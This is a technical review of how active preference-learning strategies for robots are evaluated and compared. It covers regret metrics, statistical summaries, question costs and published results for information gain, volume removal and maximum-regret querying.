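Many tasks also have only a few distinct outcomes. When Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random settings of the weights for the driving task, the cost errors of the resulting paths clustered around a few values, although the car could steer and accelerate continuously. The mobile robot had between 5 and 32 pre-computed paths for each pair of start and goal. In such tasks, the regret of the deployed trajectory for a single user stays level for several questions, then drops suddenly when the robot switches to another path. The smooth curve in a published plot is an average of many such stepped curves and doesn't show how regret falls for a typical user.

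### Averaging over users

An average can hide a group of users for whom the robot does badly. For one strategy in the mobile-robot task, Wilde and colleagues found a median path error of 0 after eight questions, but a mean of about 0.15. At least half of the runs had reached the best path, and in the rest the path cost was on average at least 30% higher than necessary. A reader given only the median might think the robot had finished learning, and one given only the mean might think the error was small for everyone. Their box plots mark both values, which makes the split visible.

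Users with a wider range of possible rewards also count for more in an average of absolute regrets. Suppose the best and worst trajectories differ by 2 units of reward for one user and by 0.2 for another, and the robot loses half of the range in both cases. The regrets are 1 and 0.1, so the average mostly reflects the first user. Fitzgerald and colleagues gave their users equal influence by scaling each result between the worst and best reward possible under the true weights. One minus their score is the deployed trajectory's regret as a share of that range.

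The right average depends on the purpose. If reward is in dollars or minutes, a user with ten times as much to lose should probably count for more. If the weights are random vectors of length 1, a large range may just reflect the units of the features, so scaling each user's regret is easier to defend.

### Counting questions to a threshold

Once the curves are sound, there are several ways to decide which strategy learned faster, and they can disagree. Suppose strategies X and Y give these average regrets:

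| Questions answered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy X | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Strategy Y | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

If a regret below 0.15 is good enough, X needs two questions and Y needs three. If regret must fall below 0.05, Y needs four questions and X never reaches that level. X improves quickly and then stalls, while Y starts slowly but ends with a third of X's regret.

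A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing these curves could decide whether X or Y wins. X reaches the target in fewer questions for some thresholds between 0.12 and 0.30, and Y does so for any threshold from 0.03 up to just under 0.10. The researcher should therefore fix the threshold before running the comparison and base it on the task, for example on the smallest loss a user would notice. If there is no obvious value, plotting the number of questions needed for every threshold is more honest than choosing one.

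Threshold comparisons are attractive because they show how many questions a method saves. Bıyık and colleagues reported one in 2020, using alignment instead of regret. A robot that began with one demonstration reached a certain level of alignment after 10 questions. Without the demonstration, it needed 30 questions to reach the same level in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in an arm-reaching task. But the paper also states that the simulated users in this experiment answered 25 questions, which doesn't fit the figures of 30 and 35, so the exact savings are doubtful.

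Average regret can also fall below a threshold well before many individual users' regret does. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and, after one question, regret is 0 for one user and 0.28 for another. The average is 0.14, which is below the threshold, although the robot still serves the second user badly. If the second user's regret stays at 0.28 until the fourth question brings it below 0.15, that user needed four questions, while the first user and the average needed only one.

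It is better to find the point where each user's regret crosses the threshold and report the median, along with the share of users whose regret never crosses it. Leaving those users out would favour a strategy that works quickly for some users and never for others. Regret can rise after a correct answer, so the researcher also has to decide whether a user counts as finished when regret first drops below the threshold or only when it stays there.

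### Area under the curve and final value

The area under the curve uses all the points instead of a single crossing. For questions 1 to 4, the regrets add up to 0.51 for X and 0.59 for Y, so X does better. Fitzgerald and colleagues reported areas for their measures of weight error, task performance and cost. A smaller area is better for error or regret, but a larger one is better for performance.

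If people are equally likely to stop after one, two, three or four questions, the average regret when they stop is the sum divided by four, which is 0.51 / 4 ≈ 0.13 with X and 0.59 / 4 ≈ 0.15 with Y. But if half of them answer all four questions and the rest are spread evenly over one, two and three, the averages are 0.115 for X and 0.108 for Y, so Y is the better choice. The unweighted area is therefore the right summary only if people are as likely to stop early as late.

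The area also depends on how long the experiment runs. If both strategies stayed at their last values, X would still have the smaller sum after five questions, at 0.60 against 0.62, but Y would have the smaller sum after six, at 0.65 against 0.69. A longer run gives more weight to the flat part of the curve, where the robot is no longer learning much.

If everyone answers the same number of questions, the final value is the natural measure, because it shows what the user gets for a fixed amount of effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies how a robot can ask about features that earlier information left unclear, reports reward after 10 questions, scaled to a common range. But the final value can't distinguish between two strategies that both finished learning before the last question, even if one learned twice as fast.

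### Spread and paired comparisons

Shaded bands around a curve can show different statistics. Habibian and colleagues' bands show the standard deviation over 100 simulated users, which measures how much users differ. Bıyık and colleagues' 2020 plots show the standard error, which measures how precisely the experiment estimated the average. With 100 users, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the same data can give wide bands in one paper and almost invisible ones in another.

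Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 for both X and Y after four questions, with 100 separate users for each. Bands of one standard deviation around the averages would overlap heavily, running from −0.01 to 0.19 for X and from −0.07 to 0.13 for Y. But the difference of 0.06 between the averages is more than four times its standard error of 0.014, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The bands also include negative regrets, which are impossible. Usually many regrets are near zero and a few are large, so quartiles describe their spread better.

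Bars of one standard error cause the opposite mistake. If two such bars just fail to overlap, the difference is about 1.4 times its own standard error, which happens fairly often by chance. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses bars of this size, so a gap between two bars in its plots isn't enough to establish a difference.

In a simulation, the researcher can test both strategies on the same users, which makes the comparison much more precise. Some users are hard to learn from whatever the robot asks, and subtracting one regret from the other for each user removes much of this shared difficulty. After three questions, the average regrets of X and Y differ by 0.02. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and separate groups of 100 users, this is 1.4 standard errors. If the researcher tests both strategies on the same 100 users and their regrets have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls from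 0.014 to 0.006, and the same difference is about three standard errors.

To estimate the uncertainty in an area or a threshold, the researcher can resample the users by drawing 100 from the original 100 with replacement, recomputing the result, and repeating the process a few thousand times. Each draw should keep a user's complete curves for both strategies together, because the points on a curve depend on one another. Choosing one summary in advance is better than testing the strategies separately after each of 20 questions, which would create 20 opportunities to find a difference by chance.

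### When questions take different amounts of time

A count of questions treats every question as equally demanding. Suppose each of X's questions takes 20 seconds and each of Y's takes 10:

| Seconds spent | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy X | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Strategy Y | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Y's regret now falls below 0.15 after 30 seconds, while X's takes 40. Y also has lower regret at every point after the start. Y reaches the 0.15 threshold first whenever its questions take less than two thirds as long as X's.

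The time includes waiting for the robot to generate each question. In a 2020 user study by Bıyık and colleagues, this took about 45 seconds per question, and several participants complained about the delay. With 15 questions, that is over 11 minutes of waiting. Generating questions in batches shortens the wait, but the robot needs more questions because it can't adapt each one to the latest answer. A plot of regret against the number of questions would show the need for more questions but not the shorter wait.

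People also take longer over some questions than others. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the fact that people answer faster when they have a strong preference. Questions that compare nearly equal trajectories will therefore take longer to answer. Even if the early questions in a run are easy, later ones can be slower because the robot has already settled the obvious points. Timing a few pilot users at the start could then underestimate how long the later questions take.

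When the robot can ask for different kinds of help, a researcher needs a common scale to compare them. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned a cost of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes-or-no judgment. They chose these values as examples and expect the right ones to depend on the application. They then plotted the error in the weights against the total cost, and a researcher could plot regret the same way.

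The robot chooses questions by dividing the information it expects from each one by the logarithm of its cost. A demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict, but the robot prefers it if it expects only 1.9 times as much information. The plotted total counts the full cost, so the robot penalizes cost less when choosing questions than the evaluation does. Dividing by the cost itself might give a different result.

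The penalty for asking a question does not always represent human effort. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) is a benchmark for robots that look for a particular object and can ask for clues. It penalises more informative types of question more heavily, because it is meant to measure how well the robot navigates without help. In preference learning, where a strategy is supposed to learn a lot from one answer, this would penalise the strategies that do so.

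The timing of a question can matter too. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) works alongside a person and treats each question as an interruption, with a penalty that is highest right after the previous question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks only if its uncertainty about the person's goal, as a share of the maximum possible uncertainty, exceeds the current penalty. Two questions in quick succession therefore carry a larger total penalty than the same two spread further apart, a difference that neither the number of questions nor the time spent answering them would capture.

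A robot can also use the cost of each question to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues' 2020 method stops when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. They proved that this is the best time to stop in expectation. Information gain has diminishing returns, so if no question is worth its cost now, none will be later.

However, the proof is about information, and the robot may still ask questions whose answers no longer change its behaviour. The cost in Bıyık and colleagues' experiment was lower for questions in which one feature differed much more than the others, and it didn't measure anyone's time. They set its overall size by finding where alignment levelled off for 100 simulated users, then tested the rule on another 100.

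Stopping rules also complicate the plot, since some users will answer 6 questions and others 15. If the average at question 10 includes only the people still answering, the curve may rise even though nobody's regret has increased. The researcher should keep users in the average after the robot stops asking, using their final regret.

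## What comparisons of query strategies have found

Habibian and colleagues compared four query strategies in simulation: random questions, information gain, revealing questions and the combined strategy. They scored each strategy by robot regret and two other measures, and the three measures produced different rankings.

The experiments used two tasks. In one, a robot arm moves across a table, and the simulated user cares about the arm's height, its distance from a ball and whether it ends above a bowl. In the other, the user cares about a car's speed, its distance from obstacles and its distance from the centre of the lane. Each of the 100 simulated users answered 20 questions and could say "I don't know".

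### Regret, human error and question difficulty

On both tasks, regret fell quickly and at about the same rate with information gain and the combined strategy. Purely revealing questions did about as well as random ones. Habibian and colleagues plot these results but give no table of values, so the results support a ranking of the strategies but not a claim that, for example, one needs half as many questions as another.

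The second measure was human error, which is how far the person misjudges what the robot has learned. The revealing and combined strategies did well on this measure, while questions chosen for information gain did no better than random ones.

To see why, suppose the robot knows that it should stack the dishes but is unsure how high to carry them. In Habibian and colleagues' example, the summary of what it has learned gives stacking distance an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0, and height an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. They assume that the person expects the robot's questions to resemble this summary:

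P(question | summary) ∝ exp(−squared distance between the question's averages and standard deviations and those in the summary)

An informative question might compare a trajectory that stacks the dish and stays at height 0 with one that misses the stack by 1 unit and stays at height 1. Across the two trajectories, both features have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The question's squared distance from the robot's real summary is 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.54. A robot that was also unsure about stacking could have a summary at a distance of 0 from this question.

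If we ignore the normalising factors and the person starts out undecided between these two summaries, one such question makes them 63% confident that the robot is unsure about stacking, and three make them 83% confident. But the robot knew about stacking all along, and its regret would reflect that.

The simulated people interpret questions with the same formula that the revealing robot uses to choose them, so the simulation's design accounts for part of the low human error. The formula has some support outside the simulation from an online survey, in which 50 people correctly inferred from revealing questions what a robot was unsure about.

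The third measure, question difficulty, is the share of questions to which the user answered "I don't know". Random and revealing questions were easy. Questions from the information-gain and combined strategies got harder as the robot learned, though the combined strategy's were slightly easier. This makes sense because once the robot has a good estimate of θ, the questions whose answers it can't predict are mostly those comparing two trajectories with nearly equal reward, which the user also finds hard. Two random trajectories often differ a lot, so the user can answer easily, but the robot could often have predicted the answer.

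| Strategy | Robot regret | Human error | "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Falls slowly | High | Few |
| Information gain | Falls quickly | High | More in later questions |
| Revealing | Falls slowly | Low | Few |
| Combined | Falls quickly | Low | More in later questions, but slightly fewer than with information gain |

From the regret curves alone, the combined strategy appears to offer nothing over information gain, and revealing questions seem no more useful than random ones. The difference that these curves don't show matters if a person decides when to stop teaching, because someone who wrongly thinks the robot hasn't learned their preferences may keep answering questions after regret has reached zero.

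In the results above, the combined strategy gave the revealing score a weight of λ = 1. Habibian and colleagues also tried values from 0.5 to 1,000 on the robot arm. Low values brought regret close to that of pure information gain, and high values brought human error close to that of purely revealing questions. Even at 0.5, the questions revealed more than pure information-gain questions did.

The combined strategy can do well on both measures because the robot gathers information first, then shifts towards showing what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues prove that if the person answers without error, the information gain available from a new question shrinks towards zero, so the revealing score eventually decides which question the robot asks.

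Varying how many recent questions the simulated person remembers had no effect on regret, because memory doesn't change the person's answers in the model. A person who remembered only the latest question made no progress in understanding the robot, but remembering three was enough to bring human error to its lowest level.

### Good behaviour and poor questions

Robot regret measures the quality of what the robot would do, not of the trajectories it shows the person while learning. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that information gain leads a robot to show poor trajectories just when it has nearly learned θ\*. At that stage, the robot favours options with equal estimated reward but very different features.

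Suppose a task has three features, and the possible feature vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1 around zero. The options with a given reward r form a circle of radius √(1 − r²). Two options can be at most 1.2 apart at a reward of 0.8, but 2 apart at a reward of 0. A robot looking for the widest contrast therefore shows trajectories with rewards of about zero, even when it could find one with a reward of nearly 1. Its regret would be close to zero, but the person would see no sign of progress. This problem would not arise in a task where the most distinct options also have high rewards.

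Dennler and colleagues' alternative builds on a search method that samples trajectories around the current best guess and moves towards the ones the person ranks highly. It groups the samples into clusters and shows the person the centre of each, so the options are good but still easy to tell apart. They report that its suggestions matched the preferences of simulated and real users better than existing methods' suggestions did.

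### Asking which feature mattered

A robot can also learn more from each question by asking for a fuller answer. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) compared asking people only which trajectory they preferred with also asking which feature was most responsible for that preference. The extra answer helps when the options differ in several ways. If a passenger rejects a car that drives fast and strays from its lane, the choice alone does not show which of the two they disliked.

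Their simulated car had seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and alignment with the road. The robot chose each question by volume removal from a pool of 7,000, for both kinds of question. Basu and colleagues simulated 20 settings of the true weights and up to 40 questions, and scored the robot in four ways:

- the probability that its belief assigned to θ\*
- the total probability of all weights whose dot product with θ\* was above 0.9
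- the dot product of θ\* with the most probable weights
- regret, averaged over several test environments

This regret is measured on the trajectory the robot deploys when it acts on its most probable weights. The paper's formula subtracts the best reward from the robot's reward, which would make regret negative, but the results treat lower regret as better.

The richer questions did better on all four measures. With users who made no mistakes, the kind of question accounted for about 32% of the variation in the probability of θ\*, 4% in the probability of nearby weights, 0.6% in the dot product and 1.3% in regret, after excluding variation explained by other factors. These shares are calculated as F / (F + 778), using F statistics of 374, 34, 5 and 10, respectively, each with 778 residual degrees of freedom.

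These shares suggest that richer questions had a much more consistent effect on the belief in θ\* than on the driving, though they don't show how much reward the passenger gained. Reporting only the probability of θ\* would have made the advantage look more decisive than it was for the car's behaviour.

Basu and colleagues then simulated users who make mistakes, basing the error rates on a small pilot study. In the pilot, people answered comparisons more accurately when they were also asked a feature question. The usual choice model can represent this with a coefficient β that multiplies the difference in reward. The average estimate of β was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. If the rewards differ by 0.5, a person picks the better trajectory 69% of the time when β is 1.6 and 94% of the time when it is 5.65.

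Basu and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may have been easier because, when the robot also asked about features, it chose trajectories that differed in only a few of them. The simulation gave the two groups of users different error rates, so the advantage of richer questions comes from this gain in accuracy as well as from the information in the feature answers.

All four measures again favoured the richer questions, with F statistics above 335. The experiment repeated each of the 20 settings 100 times, giving the tests about 100,000 degrees of freedom, so an F of 335 corresponds to only 0.3% of the variance. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance in the answers, but it is based on only 20 sets of preferences.

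For one setting of the weights, Basu and colleagues found that letting users skip feature questions they were unsure about raised the total probability of weights near θ\* from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 questions. They then built this skipping into the robot's model, so that it could avoid questions the user would skip, but the probability unexpectedly fell to 0.23. They suspect that this more accurate model of the person interacted badly with volume removal.

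Ten people also answered 20 questions of each kind and then chose between the two resulting trajectories in ten new driving situations. They chose the trajectory learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. However, each richer question requires two answers, so the two sets of 20 questions didn't take equal effort.

### Information gain against volume removal

The main evidence that information gain works better than volume removal comes from 2019 experiments by Bıyık and colleagues. They simulated 100 users with random weights on each of four tasks: a simple mathematical system with six state variables, a car, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and an arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "about equal".

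These experiments measured alignment, not regret, and averaged it over the belief. Bıyık and colleagues reported the comparison again in 2020 with the same metric and the same four tasks. Their paper incorporates the earlier work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Higher alignment doesn't guarantee lower regret. In the tray example, the person's weights are (0.6, 0.8) and their favourite is the compromise trajectory, B. Suppose one robot has learned the weights (0.34, 0.94) and another (0.91, 0.42). The first robot has the higher alignment, 0.96 against 0.88, but it deploys the slow trajectory, C, and its regret is 0.18. The second deploys B, so its regret is zero. The first robot's weights are closer to the person's, but they lie past the point where the best trajectory changes from B to C.

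When alignment improves faster, regret will often fall faster too, since a robot that knows θ\* exactly also knows the best trajectory. But the advantage in regret could be larger, smaller or zero, depending on how many different trajectories are best for some θ near θ\*. The regret results of Habibian and colleagues don't show how volume removal compares, because they didn't include it.

A theorem by Bıyık and colleagues applies to a robot that chooses one question at a time by information gain. It guarantees that the robot's sequence of questions is at least 1 − ε times as informative as the best possible sequence if the robot asks log(1/ε) times as many questions. With ε = 0.1, a robot that asks 23 questions gets at least 90% as much information as the best 10 would provide. Bıyık and colleagues describe this method as having "bounded regret", but the theorem does not limit how much reward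 the person loses.

Their study with people comes closer to measuring behaviour. Fifteen participants answered 15 questions from each strategy for the car and for the tossing robot. They then compared a trajectory optimised for the weights learned with information gain to one optimised for the weights learned with volume removal, and significantly preferred the information-gain trajectory on both tasks. This supports a claim about what the robot would do, but preference ratings don't show how much the two trajectories differed in reward. Bıyık and colleagues left the reaching arm out of this test because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

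Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, and people rated the information gain questions as easier on all three tasks in the study.

Later papers have treated information gain as the standard choice because of this evidence. For example, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) uses information-gain questions for every baseline in its main simulations, citing Bıyık and colleagues for better convergence and easier questions. That summary is fair if "convergence" means convergence of the weights.

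### Robotics comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent robotics papers rarely report regret by name, but some report the true reward of the trajectory that the robot would choose. This is enough to rank strategies. For a given user, the best possible reward is the same whichever strategy the robot used, so it cancels out:

regret with X − regret with Y = reward with Y − reward with X

Regret here is measured for the deployed trajectory. A researcher needs to know the best possible reward only to say how far each strategy still falls short of it.

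In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this measure for robots that learn from remarks such as "move farther from the stove". The robot shows one trajectory at a time, and the user says how to improve it. They tested six methods on two simulated arms, one lifting a cube and one pressing a button. They simulated five users for the first task and three for the second, with three runs each.

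They also measured cross-entropy, which is lower when the learned reward function better predicts which of two trajectories the user would prefer. On both tasks, when a robot learned from randomly chosen comparisons, its cross-entropy improved but the true reward of its chosen trajectory got worse. This can happen when the robot gets better at ordering mediocre trajectories but still ranks the wrong one first. Cross-entropy averages over many pairs, most of which don't include the best trajectory, whereas the true reward depends only on the trajectory the robot ranks first.

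Randomly chosen language questions beat random comparisons on both measures, and choosing the language questions by information gain improved the results further. Differences among the active methods were smaller. Hirota and colleagues' method had the best cross-entropy on both tasks, but its reward improved only slightly faster than the others' on the button task and was about equal to theirs on the cube task. With so few simulated users, small differences in reward wouldn't show which active method is best.

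In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot's starting belief made more difference than its rule for choosing questions. The robot begins with ten demonstrations that neglect one or two features of the task. The standard method turns them into a belief and then chooses questions by information gain. The new method keeps what the demonstrations show about the well-taught features, discards what they seem to show about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by the same rule.

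Averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the new starting belief improved reward by 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10. The score was the average true reward of the 20 trajectories the robot ranked highest, scaled by the range of possible rewards. The same percentage gain in reward can mean very different changes in regret. If 13% is a relative gain, a rise in scaled reward from 0.50 to 0.565 would cut the shortfall from the maximum by 13%, while a rise from 0.80 to 0.904 would cut it by more than half.

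The same experiments included a robot that tells the user which features to focus on, and the simulated user then answers as if the other features didn't exist. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, reward rose over the first few questions and then fell. The answers taught the robot about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others. When the robot used the standard starting belief, it did worse with these explanations than without them in all four simulated settings.

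With twelve real participants, however, explanations significantly increased reward after 10 questions, averaged over both starting beliefs. This may be because people told to focus on one feature still pay some attention to the others, which the simulated users could not do.

Other recent comparisons use measures less closely related to regret. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) counts the questions needed to bring the error in predicting simulated users' preferences down to 10%. It took 958 questions chosen at random, 563 chosen by information gain, and 413 chosen by boundary lookahead, a strategy that concentrates on areas where the robot can't yet tell which option the person prefers.

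The paper's explanation is that when there are many features, choosing questions by information gain can lead the robot to ask about unusual outcomes for which it has little data. Reward functions that fit the answers so far make conflicting predictions about these outcomes, so a question about them looks informative even if its answer does little to improve predictions about other outcomes. The same could happen with regret if none of the unusual outcomes is ever the best one, but the experiment didn't test this. The counts come from the average learning curves, so they don't show how many questions a typical user would need.

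*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) used 10 simulated users to test CRED, a method that also varies the environment when generating questions. Compared with the best baseline, CRED reduced a measure called reward difference by 84% in a grid world and 97% on street maps. It raised policy accuracy by only 5 percentage points in the grid world and 1 on street maps.

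CRED's reductions are relative and its gains in accuracy are absolute, so the figures don't show that it learned the reward much better but hardly changed the behaviour. If the baseline was already 94% accurate, a gain of 5 points would remove five sixths of the remaining errors, about the same proportion as the 84% reduction. To compare the two results, a reader needs the baseline's accuracy as well as the gain.

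A later study, *CRED* (2026), tested the method with people, who answered six questions per task. The instructions defined the true reward function, and the score was the correlation between true and learned rewards. On a navigation task, the median correlation was 0.78 for CRED, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two baselines. Correlation has the same weakness as cross-entropy here, since it depends on how the robot scores all the test trajectories, not just the one it scores highest.

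### Choosing preference questions for language models

Developers also train language models on people's choices between two responses, so they too have to choose which pairs to ask about. The equivalent of regret would be the reward gap between the best possible policy and the trained one. Nobody can search all possible responses for the best one, but the best reward cancels out when two strategies are compared, as it does for robots. A researcher who trusts some reward function as a stand-in for θ\* can therefore rank the strategies by the average reward of the models they produce.

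*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that active selection does not consistently outperform random selection on the same budget in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on preferred and rejected responses while the model keeps generating new ones. The active strategy first selects cases where the model is uncertain, then filters the pairs by the difference in reward between the two responses.

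The paper suggests a reason why robots and language models might differ. A language model has already learned a great deal before anyone asks about preferences, and its responses are varied and relevant to what it still has to learn, so even a random pair may be a useful question. A robot arm that starts with a uniform belief over θ has no such advantage, and many random pairs of trajectories only confirm what it could have predicted. The paper also notes that simple baselines can look surprisingly strong under some evaluators, so the result depends partly on the evaluator.

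### Which rankings hold across tasks

The most consistent result in robotics is that actively chosen questions beat random ones. Questions chosen by information gain beat random ones on regret in Habibian and colleagues' two tasks, on reward with Hirota and colleagues' language feedback, and on prediction error with many more features. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, noisier answers made every strategy need more questions but also increased the relative advantage of active strategies. The language-model result suggests that this ranking depends on how much the learner already knows and on what a random question looks like.

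In the studies covered here, richer answers also beat plain comparisons in all three tasks where researchers tested them: driving, lifting a cube and pressing a button. The researchers measured learning speed by the number of questions, and the ranking could differ if measured by time, should people take much longer to explain a choice than to make one.

Information gain consistently did better than volume removal, on alignment in four tasks and on people's choice of final trajectory in two. It is reasonable to expect lower regret too, but these experiments don't establish how much lower.

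None of the more sophisticated strategies consistently performs best. Boundary lookahead beat information gain when there were many features, and maximum-regret querying beat it in some driving tests by Wilde and colleagues. The active methods in Hirota and colleagues' study earned similar rewards.

Studies disagree even on which strategies produce easier questions. Bıyık and colleagues' simulated users made slightly fewer mistakes with information gain than with random questions, but Habibian and colleagues' users found random questions easier. Bıyık and colleagues counted wrong answers, while Habibian and colleagues counted "I don't know" responses. They also drew random questions from different sets of trajectories. Random questions are hard if the trajectories tend to be similar, and mostly easy if the trajectories vary widely. A claim that a strategy produces easier questions than random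 selection therefore needs a description of the random questions.

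## Choosing questions in order to reduce regret

A robot that maximises information gain tries to reduce its uncertainty about the weights even when the uncertainty makes no difference to what it will do. Suppose the robot with the tray has narrowed its belief to two equally likely settings of the weights, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). An error-free answer to "A or C" would tell them apart, because a person with the first weights prefers the smooth trajectory, C, and a person with the second prefers the fast one, A. The question therefore has an information gain of one bit, the most that a two-option question can have. But both people would like the compromise, B, best, so the robot will carry out B whatever the answer is. Robot regret is already zero, so the question takes up the person's time without reducing regret.

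Several strategies avoid such questions by scoring each one on what its answer could change about the robot's behaviour.

### Maximum-regret querying step by step

Wilde and colleagues first formulated the problem for a person who never makes mistakes. Each answer then rules out some weights, but finding the pair with the largest losses among the rest is a non-convex optimisation problem and hard to solve, so the algorithm works with a random sample of weights instead:

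1. Draw a set of candidate weights and find the best trajectory for each.
2. For every pair of candidates, calculate the symmetric regret. This is the reward lost if the robot carries out the first candidate's best trajectory for a person with the second candidate's weights, plus the loss in the opposite case.
3. Multiply the symmetric regret by the belief in each of the two candidates.
4. Show the person the two best trajectories of the highest-scoring pair.
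5. Multiply the belief in every candidate that agrees with the answer by 0.85 and the belief in every other candidate by 0.15. Rescale, and go back to step 3.

After the last question, the robot carries out the trajectory that is best for the mean weights. It does the planning for steps 1 and 2 only once, before the first question.

With the tray and the belief of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, there are three pairs to score:

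| Pair of weights | Trajectories | Symmetric regret | Product of beliefs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | A and B | 0.38 + 0.30 = 0.68 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | A and C | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) | B and C | 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48 | 0.125 | 0.060 |

The robot asks "A or C", even though it considers each of the extreme people less likely than the one in the middle. If the person picks C, the robot's belief in (1, 0) falls to about 6%. "B or C" then has the highest score, so the robot asks that next.

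The product in step 3 uses the belief in each individual candidate, not the total belief in all the candidates that share a best trajectory. At the start, every candidate is equally likely, so the first question depends only on the losses. With 200 candidates, the robot's first question could compare two trajectories that are each best for only one candidate, even if a third trajectory is best for the other 198.

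### Tests against information gain

In 2020, Wilde and colleagues compared this strategy with information gain on three tasks, with 10 questions per run and 200 runs per task. The Driver task has a car and four features. Extended Driver adds more features, such as sideways acceleration and minimum speed. Mobile uses the robot that crosses a building, with one weight for each of 18 areas and one for travel time. The researchers measured the path error (the relative regret of the deployed trajectory) and a weight error based on alignment.

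| Task | Weight error | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Smaller with information gain | Maximum regret ahead from questions 2 to 8, slightly behind in the last two |
| Extended Driver | Little progress with either | Information gain ahead at first, then stalls after question 6; maximum regret near 0 by question 8 |
| Mobile | Equally poor with both | Nearly all maximum-regret runs at the best path by question 5; information gain still has a mean error of about 0.15 at question 8 |

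On Driver, the maximum-regret robot drove about as well as the information-gain robot, though it knew less about the weights. On Extended Driver, the information-gain robot finished with a median error of about 0.05, and a quarter of its runs did considerably worse.

The maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer, although Wilde and colleagues did not design them to be. On Driver, the simulated user's mean probability of giving the correct answer was 0.94, compared with 0.84 for information gain. On Extended Driver, it was 0.96 compared with 0.92. When each of two trajectories would be a serious mistake if the user's preferences favored the other, their rewards usually differ a lot, so the user can tell which is better.

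Easier questions complicate the comparison, because a robot that receives fewer wrong answers will learn faster even if its questions are no better chosen. The comparison is cleanest in Mobile, where users answered correctly about 99% of the time with both strategies and both robots chose from the same paths, so neither factor can explain the large gap in path error. A likely explanation is that a route between two given points passes through only some of the 18 areas, so many of the weights can't affect the robot's choice. The robots also differed in their assumptions about users' accuracy. The maximum-regret robot assumed a fixed accuracy of 85%, while the information-gain robot, which came from Bıyık and colleagues' code, assumed that accuracy depended on the difference in reward.

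Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, implemented maximum-regret querying themselves as a baseline, and it performed worse than the original paper had reported. They suspected differences in the reward model, the environment or the scoring of questions, but couldn't check because the original code wasn't public. Using the original paper's simpler reward model gave similar results. The large advantage on Extended Driver and Mobile therefore comes from one team's implementation.

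### The value of information

Maximum-regret querying looks for a pair of costly mistakes, but it doesn't calculate how much regret the answer would remove. Work on product recommendation has a measure that does. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, call the expected value of information the natural criterion for choosing questions. In the definition given by *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), it is the expected improvement in the best recommendation. For a robot, that becomes

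value(q) = Σ P(a) × max_ξ [θ̄_a · f(ξ)] − max_ξ [θ̄ · f(ξ)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers a, and θ̄_a stands for the mean weights after answer a. The subtracted term is the expected reward of the trajectory that the robot would carry out now. The sum is the expected reward of the trajectory that it would carry out after hearing the answer.

This value equals the expected fall in the deployed trajectory's regret, averaged over people drawn from the robot's belief. Asking a question doesn't change the best possible reward for any person, so that term cancels when the robot compares regret before and after the question. The robot can therefore choose questions directly to reduce regret without knowing θ\*, as long as its belief is reasonable.

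In the tray example, B currently has an expected reward of 0.84. If the robot asks "A or C", there is a 25% chance that the person says A, and the robot would then deploy A for a reward of 1. Otherwise it would still deploy B, now with an expected reward of 0.887. The value of asking is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.887 − 0.84 = 0.075.

Exact calculation is slow because the robot must find the best trajectory for every possible answer to every possible question. With 40,000 pairs to choose from, it would call the planner 80,000 times before each question. Viappiani and Boutilier say this optimisation is usually prohibitive. But they proved that, under very general assumptions, the best question of this kind is also the best set of recommendations, the set whose best member, from the person's point of view, has the highest expected reward.

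For the tray, if the robot shows B with either A or C, the person's favourite of the two is worth 0.915 on average, compared with 0.90 if it shows A with C. All three questions have the same value of 0.075, so the robot loses nothing by picking a pair that includes B. Viappiani and Boutilier's *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011) states in its subtitle that there is no trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A robot following this approach would avoid showing people poor trajectories late in learning, which Dennler and colleagues complained about.

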